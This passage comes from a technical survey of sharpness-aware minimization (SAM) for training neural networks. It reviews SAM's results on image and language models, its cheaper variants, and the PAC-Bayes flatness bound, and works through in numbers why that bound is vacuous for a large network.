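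Foret and colleagues also tried SAM for fine-tuning, in which a network that has already learned from a large data set continues training on another, usually smaller one. They fine-tuned two pretrained EfficientNet networks on nine image data sets each, and SAM lowered the error in all 18 cases. The smaller network's error fell from 1.16% to 0.63% on a data set of flowers and from 8.15% to 6.80% on one of aircraft, but only from 7.68% to 7.44% on CIFAR-100. The error of the larger network, EfficientNet-L2, fell from 11.8% to 11.39% on ImageNet. Most of these gains are a fraction of a percentage point, but fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining, so doubling its computation is easier to accept.

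### Comparisons at equal computation

Foret and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments at three training lengths, so a SAM run can be compared with an ordinary run of twice as many epochs, which takes the same amount of compute. The table gives the test error of residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers.

| Network | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs |
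|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 18.5% |

With the smaller budget, SAM is slightly worse on ResNet-50 and better by 0.7 and 1.1 points on the deeper networks. With the larger budget, it is better on all three. Part of that advantage comes from the ordinary runs overfitting between 200 and 400 epochs, which stopping earlier would have avoided. But SAM with 200 epochs still beats the best ordinary result at any training length by 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8 points.

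SAM's advantage on ImageNet comes partly from making better use of long training. Networks trained with SAM were still improving at 400 epochs, where ResNet-152 reached 18.4% error, whereas ordinary training gained nothing more from the extra computation. These figures give no reason to use SAM for a short ResNet-50 run.

Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024), in *SAMPa*, made the same kind of comparison on CIFAR with five convolutional networks. They trained with SGD for 400 epochs and with SAM for 200, and used a held-out tenth of the training data to choose which checkpoint to test. Average accuracy was 95.52% with SGD and 95.81% with SAM on CIFAR-10, and 77.92% and 78.90% on CIFAR-100. SAM had the higher mean in all ten comparisons, but in two of them its lead was under 0.1 points, well inside the variation between runs. The largest gain was 1.8 points, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100.

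Comparisons between SAM and SGD depend on tuning as well as computation. Chen and Zhou tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SAM on each data set and reused those settings for the other methods where they could. A separately tuned SGD baseline might have narrowed SAM's lead, which reached 5.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

The largest gains are on image networks without convolutions. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches, treats them as a sequence and learns which patches to combine. An MLP-Mixer does something similar with plain fully connected layers. These networks have fewer built-in assumptions about images, so they have more to learn from the data.

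Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained all three kinds from scratch on ImageNet. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and dropout before adding SAM and did not retune them afterwards. They also tried strong augmentation and repeated the runs on a random tenth of the images. The table gives accuracies for networks with 59 to 87 million weights.

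| Training | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet, ordinary | 78.5% | 74.6% | 66.4% |
| All of ImageNet, SAM | 79.3% | 79.9% | 77.4% |
| All of ImageNet, strong augmentation | 78.8% | 79.6% | 76.5% |
| All of ImageNet, SAM and strong augmentation | 78.9% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| One tenth, ordinary | 54.6% | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| One tenth, SAM | 57.1% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
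| One tenth, strong augmentation | 59.2% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| One tenth, SAM and strong augmentation | 59.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |

On the full data set, SAM added 0.8 points to the ResNet, 5.3 to the vision transformer and 11.0 to the Mixer. The transformer had trailed the ResNet by almost four points without SAM but overtook it with SAM. A hybrid network, in which a transformer works on features from a ResNet-50, gained 2.7 points, about half as much as the pure transformer of similar size. Larger networks also gained more, with a small Mixer gaining 4.1 points compared with 11.0 for the larger one.

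These comparisons are at equal epochs, so SAM had twice the computation. I doubt that explains much of the gap.

The transformer trained without SAM had a lower training loss than the one trained with it (0.65 against 0.82), so training it for longer would probably have fitted the training images even more closely without improving its results on new images.

Strong augmentation provides much of SAM's benefit here, as it did with PyramidNet. With augmentation, SAM adds 1.9 points to the transformer, 1.6 to the Mixer and almost nothing to the ResNet, which does better with SAM alone. More data has a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues used SAM to pretrain on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet without SAM, the gains fell to 0.3 points for the ResNet, 1.4 for the transformer and 2.3 for the Mixer. They listed the smaller gains as a limitation of the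 method. When only a tenth of ImageNet was available, SAM more than doubled the Mixer's accuracy.

SAM improved accuracy more on ImageNet-C, a set of test images degraded by noise, blur and bad weather, than on clean images. The gain on ImageNet-C was 9.9 points for the transformer and 15.0 for the Mixer. SAM also made the choice of optimiser matter less. Without SAM, the transformer reached 71.5% with SGD, three points behind Adam. Adding SAM raised accuracy to 79.1% with SGD and 79.9% with Adam.

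The size of the transformer gain depends on the training recipe. Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, also trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for 300 epochs and found a gain of 2.0 points, from 69.16% to 71.19%. Their baseline was more than five points below the one Chen and colleagues tuned, so the two studies differed in more than their use of SAM.

### SAM with AdamW and Muon

Most transformers are now trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, or increasingly with Muon. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a long list of numbers. Any matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which G stretches its input along those directions. Muon keeps a running average of the gradients, replaces its nonzero singular values with 1 and subtracts η times the result, UVᵀ,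 from the weights. This changes the layer's output for an input x by at most η‖x‖. Several developers of large language models use Muon.

Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, asked whether SAM still helps with Muon, and whether the ascent step should also respect the matrix structure. Standard SAM limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Their spectral version limits the largest singular value of the perturbation to each weight matrix. The steepest ascent direction under that limit is

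ε = ρ UVᵀ for each layer, where UΣVᵀ is that layer's gradient.

Each weight matrix gets its own full radius ρ, whereas standard SAM divides one radius among all the weights. To first order, the penalty on the loss is ρ times the sum of all the singular values of the layers' gradients, plus a term for the weights that do not form matrices. In standard SAM, the penalty is ρ times the length of the gradient.

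A small vision transformer trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 for 120, with three runs per method. The base optimiser was AdamW for the transformer and SGD with decoupled weight decay for the ResNet.

| Ascent step | Descent step | ViT-S/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AdamW or SGD | 74.26% | 77.35% |
| None | Muon | 74.95% | 77.05% |
| Standard SAM | AdamW or SGD | 79.17% | 77.99% |
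| Standard SAM | Muon | 79.97% | 77.84% |
| Spectral SAM | AdamW or SGD | 78.71% | 77.77% |
| Spectral SAM | Muon | 80.23% | 78.55% |

Standard SAM raises accuracy by about the same amount whichever optimiser takes the descent step, close to 5 points on the transformer and 0.6 to 0.8 on the ResNet. Spectral SAM helps more with Muon than without it, and the two together give the best accuracy on both networks. Their lead over standard SAM with Muon is 0.71 points on the ResNet and 0.26 on the transformer, where it is small compared with the gain from using SAM at all.

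Zhong and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay without SAM and then tuned only the perturbation, which favours the baselines. They also trained all methods for the same number of epochs, which favours SAM. The ResNet-50 gain agrees with earlier gains at equal epochs, which were 0.4 points in the 100-epoch runs of Foret and colleagues and 0.7 in those of Chen and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues did not test language models, where Muon is most common. A more recent proposal, *Sharpness-Aware Muon* (2026), guides the perturbation with the optimiser's momentum.

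### Language tasks and the search for cases with no gain

The evidence for language models is more mixed. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, reported gains on the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections of language-understanding tasks and on four question-answering benchmarks. The gains were particularly large on tasks with little training data, which fits the pattern on ImageNet.

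Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer for text, on the nine GLUE tasks, with ten runs for each. The average score rose from 74.6 with AdamW to 76.6 with SAM. Most of the gain came from one small task, WNLI, where accuracy rose from 26.4% to 41.2%. WNLI has two possible answers, so both figures are worse than guessing. Without it, the average gain is about half a point. SAM did better on six of the other eight tasks. Accuracy on RTE, another small task, fell from 62.4% to 60.6%, and the correlation score on STS-B, which measures sentence similarity, fell from 85.4 to 85.0.

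*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour et al., 2022) is the broadest comparison. It compares SAM with stochastic weight averaging (SWA) on 42 tasks covering images, text and graphs, with several kinds of network for each. SWA trains in the ordinary way and averages the weights from many points along the run, which also tends to end in flatter regions and adds almost no computation. SAM did better on most language tasks and SWA on most graph tasks, such as predicting the properties of a node or a missing link. The data set and the architecture both affected whether either method worked.

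In some cases neither method helped. Kaddour and colleagues noticed that in those cases the loss and the accuracy had clearly different shapes as the weights varied. This is a plausible reason for SAM to fail, because SAM flattens the loss while the benchmark measures accuracy.

### Large language models and preference training

Compute time and memory are the main obstacles to using SAM on large language models. Earlier researchers developed a variant for pretraining them, Functional SAM, and got good results. But Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* that it takes more than six times as long as AdamW and uses twice the memory, which rules it out even for medium-sized models. They proposed changing the training data instead. They briefly train a small proxy model, find the examples whose loss stays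 high, and repeat or augment those examples in the data for the real model. With AdamW and Muon, this raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning by up to 18% in relative terms for models of 0.6 to 2.7 billion weights. The idea comes from an analysis of SAM in a simplified transformer, but the gain comes from the changed data rather than from SAM.

SAM takes less computation if it perturbs only a small part of the model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, but a known side effect is that the probability of the preferred answer can itself fall. Luo and colleagues argued that this happens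 because the model's errors grow quickly along directions of high curvature, growth that SAM should restrain.

Logits-SAM applies the ascent step only to the output layer, which holds 4.64% of the weights of Pythia-2.8B and 1.81% of those of Mistral-7B, the two main test models. The perturbation needs only quantities from the ordinary forward pass, so training needs one full forward and backward pass per step instead of two. Logits-SAM made training 2 to 3% longer. Full SAM nearly doubled the time per step and, on the same hardware, ran out of memory even with one example per batch.

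Luo and colleagues added logits-SAM to DPO and two related methods and tested them on dialogue, summarisation and instruction-following, with other language models as judges. Logits-SAM improved all 24 scores. On dialogue, it raised the share of DPO's answers that the judge preferred to the human-chosen ones from 56.35% to 60.51%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it raised DPO's win rate from 19.0% to 23.1%. In a safety test with Gemma-2B, ordinary DPO lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 72.3% to 70.8%, while DPO with logits-SAM raised it to 75.4%.

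The gains depend on the radius ρ. For DPO on both the dialogue and the summarisation data, ρ = 10⁻⁴ was the only one of four values that beat the baseline on both win rates. At ρ = 10⁻², every win rate was below the baseline. The headline figures for those two data sets use the best radius, so they probably slightly overstate what a new user would get without tuning ρ.

### Noisy labels

SAM's largest reported gains are on data with wrong labels. Foret and colleagues randomly changed a fraction of the CIFAR-10 training labels, trained a ResNet-32 and measured accuracy on a clean test set. They expected SAM to help because wrong labels perturb the loss surface. With 60% of the labels changed, SGD reached 48.2% and SAM 90.5%. MentorMix, the best specialised method they listed, reached 91.3%. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, reached 83.8% in their own runs.

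Xie and colleagues repeated the test, also with a ResNet-32, and got a much smaller difference. The table compares their 2024 figures with the original ones.

| Labels changed | SGD, 2020 | SAM, 2020 | SGD, 2024 | SAM, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 88.65% | 92.20% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 93.4% | 84.24% | 89.78% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 90.5% | 76.29% | 83.83% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 77.9% | 44.44% | 48.01% |

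At 60% label noise, SAM's gain over SGD is 42 points in the original runs but 7.5 in Xie and colleagues' 2024 runs, where SGD did far better and SAM did worse. They gave SGD twice as many epochs, softened the labels slightly and reported the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The choice of checkpoint probably matters most for SGD, since a network tends to memorise wrong labels late in training and the best checkpoint can come from before then. SAM beats SGD at every noise level in both studies, so the evidence that it helps is solid, but the 42-point gain depends on a baseline with little protection against memorising.

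### What cheaper variants keep

SAM normally has to finish its first gradient before it can start the second. SAMPa, the method that Xie and colleagues introduced, removes this dependence. It takes the ascent direction from the gradient at a nearby auxiliary point y instead:

1. perturbed point = w + ρ ∇L(y)/‖∇L(y)‖
2. next y = w − η ∇L(y)
3. next w = w − η ∇L(perturbed point)

The next y is an estimate of the next weights. The gradients there and at the perturbed point do not depend on each other, so two GPUs can compute them at the same time. The better-performing version also uses the gradient at the next y in the descent step, weighted by 0.2.

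With 200 epochs each, this version averaged 95.99% on CIFAR-10 and 79.22% on CIFAR-100, against 95.81% and 78.90% for SAM. It gained slightly more over SGD than SAM did, in roughly half the time, but it does as much total computation as SAM and needs a second GPU. Xie and colleagues also proved that the version without the mixture converges with a fixed ρ, but only for convex losses.

Their comparison with five other low-compute variants of SAM is of limited use because SAM itself gained almost nothing over SGD in that setting. With a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, SAM reached 94.26% accuracy and SGD with 400 epochs reached 94.20%. Four of the five variants reached between 93.89% and 94.46%, while LookSAM, which computes the ascent step only every few updates, reached 91.42%.

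EMASAM avoids SAM's extra gradient. Many practitioners keep an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, a smoothed copy that lags behind them. Ratchatorn and Tanaka use the line from that average to the current weights as the perturbation direction, and compute a single gradient at a point ρ along it, measured from the average. They update the current weights with that gradient and test the averaged copy. The table compares EMASAM at equal epochs with plain averaging and with SAM, the only method in the table that needs two gradients per step.

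| Network and data | SGD or AdamW | SAM | Plain averaging | EMASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.62% | 79.80% | 79.25% | 79.87% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.21% | 79.41% | 81.50% | 82.34% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.50% | 84.05% | 81.96% | 82.96% |
| PyramidNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 79.15% | 80.74% | 81.86% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.45% | 76.71% | 76.51% | 76.87% |
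| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 69.16% | 71.19% | 71.04% | 72.00% |

EMASAM beats SAM in five of the six rows. Much of its advantage comes from the averaging, which alone beats SAM on two of the CIFAR-100 networks. The perturbation adds another 0.4 to 1.1 points. Its direction matters, since a random direction cut the transformer's accuracy to 46.67%.

Ratchatorn and Tanaka tuned EMASAM's radius but not SAM's. They chose EMASAM's from nine values using the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and left SAM's at its default of 0.05, although Foret and colleagues had found that the best radius on CIFAR-100 could be as high as 0.2. Tuning SAM's radius too might close some of the gap.

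Variants that need less computation than SAM lose part of its gain most clearly on the wide residual network, where SAM improved on SGD by 2.55 points. AE-SAM, which uses SAM only when it appears useful given the local loss surface, kept 1.9 of those points. SS-SAM, which chooses at random whether to use SAM at each step and so computes 1.5 gradients per step on average, kept 1.5 points. EMASAM kept the same amount with one gradient per step. MSAM, which reuses the optimiser's momentum as the perturbation direction, kept 0.8.

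## The explanation from flatness and its generalisation bound

Foret and colleagues attributed SAM's gains to flatness. They argued that SAM steers training towards flatter weights, and that flatter weights do better on new data. To check the flattening, they trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM and estimated the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. At convergence the top eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and about 1.0 with it. The claim that flatter weights should do better on new data is harder to establish. It is supported by an old argument about precision, by Bayesian statistics and by a theorem in the original SAM paper.

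### Flat minima need less precise weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber pointed out that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe. Sending a trained weight to someone who already knows the architecture takes log₂(R/Δ) bits if the weight lies in a range of width R and is sent with precision Δ. If the network at a flatter minimum still works when the error in every weight is ten times as large, Δ can be ten times larger. This saves 3.3 bits per weight, or about 120 million bits for a network with 36.5 million weights.

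Short descriptions help because they leave less room for luck. Only 2ᵇ different messages of b bits exist, so at most 2ᵇ networks have a description of that length. Any one of them might happen to fit the training examples much better than it fits new ones, but if there are few of them, probably none does. If the two people agree on the code before they see the training data, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of these networks satisfies

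population error ≤ training error + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

A network that has memorised chance details of its training sample needs a long description, because the description must include them. Weights that tolerate large perturbations cannot store much of this detail, so they should depend less on which examples were in the sample.

### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and uses the data to turn it into a posterior. For large networks, people approximate the posterior with something simple, such as a Gaussian centred at m with the same standard deviation σ for every weight. If the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero, finding the best centre means minimising

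[average of L(m + ε) over random ε] + (c/2)‖m‖²,

where each component of ε has standard deviation σ and c depends on the prior. SAM with weight decay minimises the same expression with a maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ in place of the average. For a single weight at the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the average rise in loss is ½λσ² and the largest rise is ½λρ², so σ and ρ play the same part.

The algorithms look alike too. Ujváry, Telek and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference* that the Bayesian method and SAM both compute the gradient at a perturbed copy of the current centre. The Bayesian method perturbs it at random, whereas SAM moves it towards higher loss.

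Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, proved a closer connection. They treated the average of the negative loss as a function of the Gaussian's parameters. This function is usually not convex, but it has a best convex lower bound, the largest convex function that never exceeds it (the Fenchel biconjugate). When they worked out this lower bound, the average over perturbations turned into a maximum:

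max over ε of [L(m + ε) − ‖ε‖²/(2σ²)].

Here a perturbation can have any length, but the objective penalises long ones. SAM's fixed limit ρ serves the same purpose, and a constraint in an optimisation problem can often be replaced by a penalty. Möllenhoff and Khan prove that, for every ρ and every strength of weight decay, there is a σ and another strength of weight decay for which the relaxed Bayesian objective has the same minimisers as SAM's. Their theorem assumes that SAM's worst-case perturbation has the full length ρ at the solution.

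Under this interpretation, choosing a larger ρ is like choosing a wider posterior. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, the loss has one wide valley and two narrow ones. As σ grows, the narrow valleys fade from the objective and the wide one remains.

The connection has also been useful in practice, because a Bayesian method can learn σ. Möllenhoff and Khan built a version of SAM that learns a separate variance for each weight and scales the perturbation accordingly. This version gave uncertainty estimates comparable to those of the best Bayesian methods and sometimes improved accuracy.

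The result has limits as an explanation of SAM's gains. It concerns the exact minimisers of the min-max objective, which the one-step update only approximates, and it doesn't address the population loss. The success of Bayesian training can't simply account for SAM's gains either, because Bayesian methods that learn both the centre and the variance still struggle to perform well in deep learning, as Möllenhoff and Khan note.

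Smith and Le (2018) make a different Bayesian argument, comparing minima by their evidence, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. According to *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020), the evidence penalises sharp minima and does not change when the same network is rewritten with different weights.

### The generalisation bound

The theorem of Foret and colleagues is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of bound that limits the average population loss of randomly perturbed weights. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) explains that these bounds are linked to flat minima because the average can be low only if the weights all around the trained ones also have low error.

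Write L_D(w) for the population loss, p for the number of weights and n for the number of training examples. For any ρ > 0 and any source of data, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

L_D(w) ≤ max L(w + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

 + √{ [ p log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log n / p))²) + 4 log(n/δ) + Õ(1) ] / (n − 1) }.

The maximum is SAM's objective, the training loss plus the sharpness. The square root is a complexity term that grows with the length of the weight vector and shrinks as ρ grows. Õ(1) stands for a logarithmic term, which is 8 log(6n + 3p) in the proof.

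The theorem needs one assumption about the weights:

L_D(w) ≤ average of L_D(w + ε) over Gaussian noise ε.

In words, random noise must not lower the population loss on average. For small noise, this roughly means that the trace of the population loss's Hessian is not negative. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold at the end of training but say that it need not hold for arbitrary weights. (They print the assumption with noise of scale ρ in each weight, but the proof uses much smaller noise, of scale about ρ/√p.)

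The theorem also requires a loss between 0 and 1, because its proof relies on any bound above 1 being trivially true. It therefore covers the error rate but not the cross-entropy loss that SAM perturbs in practice, which has no upper limit.

### How the proof works

The starting point is a general inequality that goes back to McAllester (1999). Choose a prior P over weights before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

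average of L_D under Q ≤ average of L under Q + √{ [KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)] / (2(n − 1)) }.

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P. It is roughly the number of nats needed to send weights drawn from Q to someone who knows only P, so it replaces the description length b in the simpler bound above. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Foret and colleagues choose Gaussians for both. The prior is centred at zero with variance s² for each weight. The posterior is centred at the trained weights w with variance σ². For this pair,

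KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ (pσ² + ‖w‖²)/s² − p + p log(s²/σ²) ].

A flat minimum allows a wide posterior, which lowers the last term of the bound. If a network's loss stays low when noise with a large σ is added to its weights, the weights take fewer bits to describe.

The prior variance that makes this expression smallest is s² = σ² + ‖w‖²/p. But w comes from the training data, and the prior must not depend on the data. The way round this is to prepare a whole grid of priors in advance, with variances

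c, c·e^(−1/p), c·e^(−2/p), and so on.

The inequality for the j-th prior gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²). These add up to δ, so all the inequalities hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, one can pick the prior from the grid that is closest to the best one from above. Its variance is too large by a factor of at most e^(1/p), which gives

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ½ [ 1 + p log(1 + ‖w‖²/(pσ²)) ].

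The grid loosens the bound very little. It adds at most 2 log(6n + 3p) to the term log(n/δ), or about 37 for a network with 36.5 million weights and 50,000 examples.

The rest of the proof replaces the average over random perturbations with a maximum. Noise of standard deviation σ in each of p weights almost always has a length close to σ√p. With σ = ρ/(√p + √(log n)), the length is at most ρ with probability at least 1 − 1/√n. In that case, the training loss at the perturbed point is at most the maximum over the ball of radius ρ. Otherwise the loss is at most 1, which adds no more than 1/√n to the average. The assumption about noise then lets L_D(w) replace the average population loss on the left. Doubling the square root covers the extra 1/√n and gives the theorem.

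Andriushchenko and Flammarion object to replacing the average loss over random perturbations with the loss at the worst perturbation, because this only loosens the original bound. The proof therefore supports training with random perturbations at least as strongly as it supports SAM, although SAM gives clearly better results.

### The bound in numbers

The wide residual network from the CIFAR experiments has about 36.5 million weights, and there are 50,000 training images. The proof itself identifies when the bound becomes trivial, which is whenever

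‖w‖² > ρ²(e^(4n/p) − 1).

With ρ = 0.05, the exponent 4n/p is 0.0055 and the right-hand side is 0.000014. The bound is therefore trivial unless the weight vector is shorter than about 0.0037, which would require a typical weight of about 0.0000006. If typical weights were 0.01, the vector would have length 60.

The next table gives the complexity term for several lengths, with δ = 0.05. An error rate can't exceed 1, so any value above 1 is vacuous.

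| Length of the weight vector | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.54 |
| 0.0037 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 66 |
| 60 | 102 |

(The term already reaches 1 at a length of about 0.0018. The proof's threshold is twice as high because it comes from a tighter version of the bound, before the final doubling.)

Describing the weights takes far more bits than recording the training labels. With a weight vector of norm 60, the KL divergence is about 10 bits per weight, or 370 million bits in total, while the correct classes of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can be recorded in about 166,000 bits.

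For this network and this amount of data, the theorem cannot guarantee an error rate better than guessing, whatever the weights and the radius ρ. If ρ is at least the length of the weight vector, the ball around the weights includes the point where all weights are zero. There the network gives every image the same scores, so its error on ten equally common classes is 90%, and the maximum in the bound is at least that high. If ρ is smaller, the complexity term is at least 22.

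The bound is also a poor guide for choosing ρ. With weights of length 60, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the complexity term from 102 to 97, while the worst-case error can rise by at most 1. Minimising the bound would therefore give a ρ far above the range that works. In one label-noise experiment by Foret and colleagues, with 60% of the labels changed, the error on clean validation images was 8.7% at ρ = 0.1 and 80.1% at ρ = 0.5.

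Foret and colleagues replaced the bound's complexity term with ordinary weight decay, noting that the term's form depends heavily on the details of the proof. SAM therefore does not minimise the bound itself, and they described the method as inspired by it. The term they replaced is around 100, while the part of the bound they kept is at most 1.

### A bound on solutions, not on algorithms

The theorem does not involve SAM's update. The PAC-Bayes inequality holds for every posterior at once, so the same formula applies to any weights that satisfy the theorem's assumption, whether they come from SGD, SAM or a random search.

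To explain SAM's gain with this theorem, one would also have to show that SAM reaches weights with a lower bound than SGD does, and that a lower bound means a lower population loss. The first may well be true, given how much SAM reduces the top eigenvalue. The second is doubtful while the complexity term is so large. For weights of length 60, a 1% difference in length changes the bound by 0.07, or seven percentage points of error, whereas SAM's whole gain on CIFAR-100 with this network was 2.3 points.

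The bound makes one testable qualitative claim, that sharpness matters together with the size of the weights. The worst-case sharpness measure that scored 0.398 in the study by Jiang and colleagues already combined the two in the PAC-Bayes way, as did an average-case measure that scored 0.360. Cheng and colleagues report that removing the weight norm barely changed these scores. They suspected that the prescribed formula was at fault, so they dropped it and compared only pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, counting how often that network still had the larger generalisation gap. With suitable measures of each, the two factors together predicted the gap well in most of their settings, which supports the general idea behind the bound more than the formula.

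### Whether later bounds escape the number of weights

Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proved a version that names the top eigenvalue λ₁ of the Hessian. It covers any loss with an upper limit B, and it assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are at most C. It also keeps the assumption that noise does not lower the population loss. Then, with high probability,

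L_D(w) ≤ L(w) + (pσ²/2) λ₁ + C p³σ³/6 + (B/(2√n)) √[ p log(1 + ‖w‖²/(pσ²)) + smaller terms ].

We can compare this with SAM by choosing σ so that the noise has a typical length of ρ, which means pσ² = ρ². The second term then becomes ½ρ²λ₁, the sharpness at a minimum. The last term is the earlier complexity term without the doubling. For the wide residual network with weights of length 60, this last term is about 51 times the largest possible loss. The third term is even larger, at about 4.6 million times C.

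Using the top eigenvalue λ₁ also makes the bound rather loose. On average, noise raises the loss by ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, which equals ½pσ²λ₁ only if the curvature is the same in every direction. Luo, Truong and colleagues preferred λ₁ to the trace partly because the trace grows with the number of weights, p, but their bound multiplies λ₁ by p.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, measure curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G, which records how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Their sharpness is S = trace(G⁻¹H), and they designed it to stay the same when someone rescales the weights without changing the network's outputs. Their bound on the generalisation gap is

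√{ (1/(2n)) [ p² / (s² S g) + log(1/δ) ] },

where s² is the prior variance and g is the smallest eigenvalue of G. The number of weights now enters squared, and they acknowledge that the constant depends on it.

The bound has a more basic problem, because S is in the denominator. It gets smaller as sharpness increases, which is the opposite of the conclusion they draw from it. The proof also uses the inequality x − 1 − log x ≤ x for every positive x, where x is the posterior variance divided by the prior variance. This is false for x below about 0.37. The logarithm is what makes a narrow posterior expensive, so dropping it removes the reason to prefer flat minima. Until someone repairs the proof, the bound gives no support to the explanation from flatness. (The accompanying experiments, on small networks trained with SGD and Adam, are separate from this.)

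Sun and Lin do avoid the number of weights, by leaving PAC-Bayes behind. They use algorithmic stability and ask how far the trained weights would move if one training example were missing. For full-batch SAM on a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, the expected generalisation gap after T steps is of order

g²/n + 1/T,

where g is now the distance that the weights must travel from their starting point to reach a very small training loss. For data that the network can separate with a margin, g grows only logarithmically as the target loss falls. With T proportional to n, the gap then shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

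The theorem requires a very small radius, ρ ≤ 1/(ηT²). With a learning rate of 0.1 and 50,000 steps, ρ can be at most 4 × 10⁻⁹. The theorem also allows ρ = 0, which is plain gradient descent, and in the proof a larger ρ only increases the bound. Sun and Lin acknowledge that their bounds do not fully explain why SAM often does better than gradient descent or SGD.

The best proof that flatness itself helps, in *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026), concerns a simple regression problem. The inputs have d Gaussian features, and the labels depend on only a few directions, plus a little noise. With n = d examples and a network with one hidden layer of at least n units, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Some of these solutions are bad, with hidden units pointing in the wrong directions. For the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative inputs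 with zero, the trace of the Hessian at such a bad solution is at least about √n times the smallest possible trace. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100.

They also proved that every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the smallest has a population loss that shrinks as n grows. The result requires low label noise and a network that can approximate the true function well. It holds even though rescaling the weights can make many solutions look flatter or sharper. Vardhan and colleagues add that earlier flatness-based bounds either do not apply to this problem or are too loose for it.

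This is close to the claim that the flatness explanation needs, but it covers only the very flattest solutions of a small class of networks. It also doesn't show that SAM finds those solutions, since a small trace is not the same as a small top eigenvalue.

### What a loose bound can still do

A vacuous bound is no more reason to distrust SAM than to distrust SGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who reject the bound as an explanation, acknowledge that tight bounds for overparameterised networks are an open problem even for ordinary training.

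Optimising the distributions in a PAC-Bayes bound can make it non-vacuous. As *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) recounts, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) did this for randomly perturbed networks on MNIST by searching numerically for the Gaussian distributions that minimised the whole bound. Some of the looseness in SAM's theorem therefore comes from its simple choices, a prior centred at zero and the same amount of noise in every weight.

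*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses such bounds in another way. It considers an idealised learner that minimises a combination of training loss, sharpness and weight norm. The learner's weights must do at least as well on this combination as any weights constructed by hand. If someone builds a transformer that solves the task and works out its sharpness and norm, the result therefore also limits the bound for the trained network, without anyone needing to know the trained weights. Combining sharpness with the norm also helps because rescaling the weights to reduce one often increases the other. Ordinary SAM training only approximates this learner, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

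The bound is loose, but it led to a good method. The idea of minimising the loss over a whole neighbourhood came from the form of the theorem.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion would accept a bound that is far too large for every method, provided it ranked the methods correctly. The existing bound does not, so they looked for an explanation in the solutions that SAM's updates tend to reach.

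## The explanation from implicit bias

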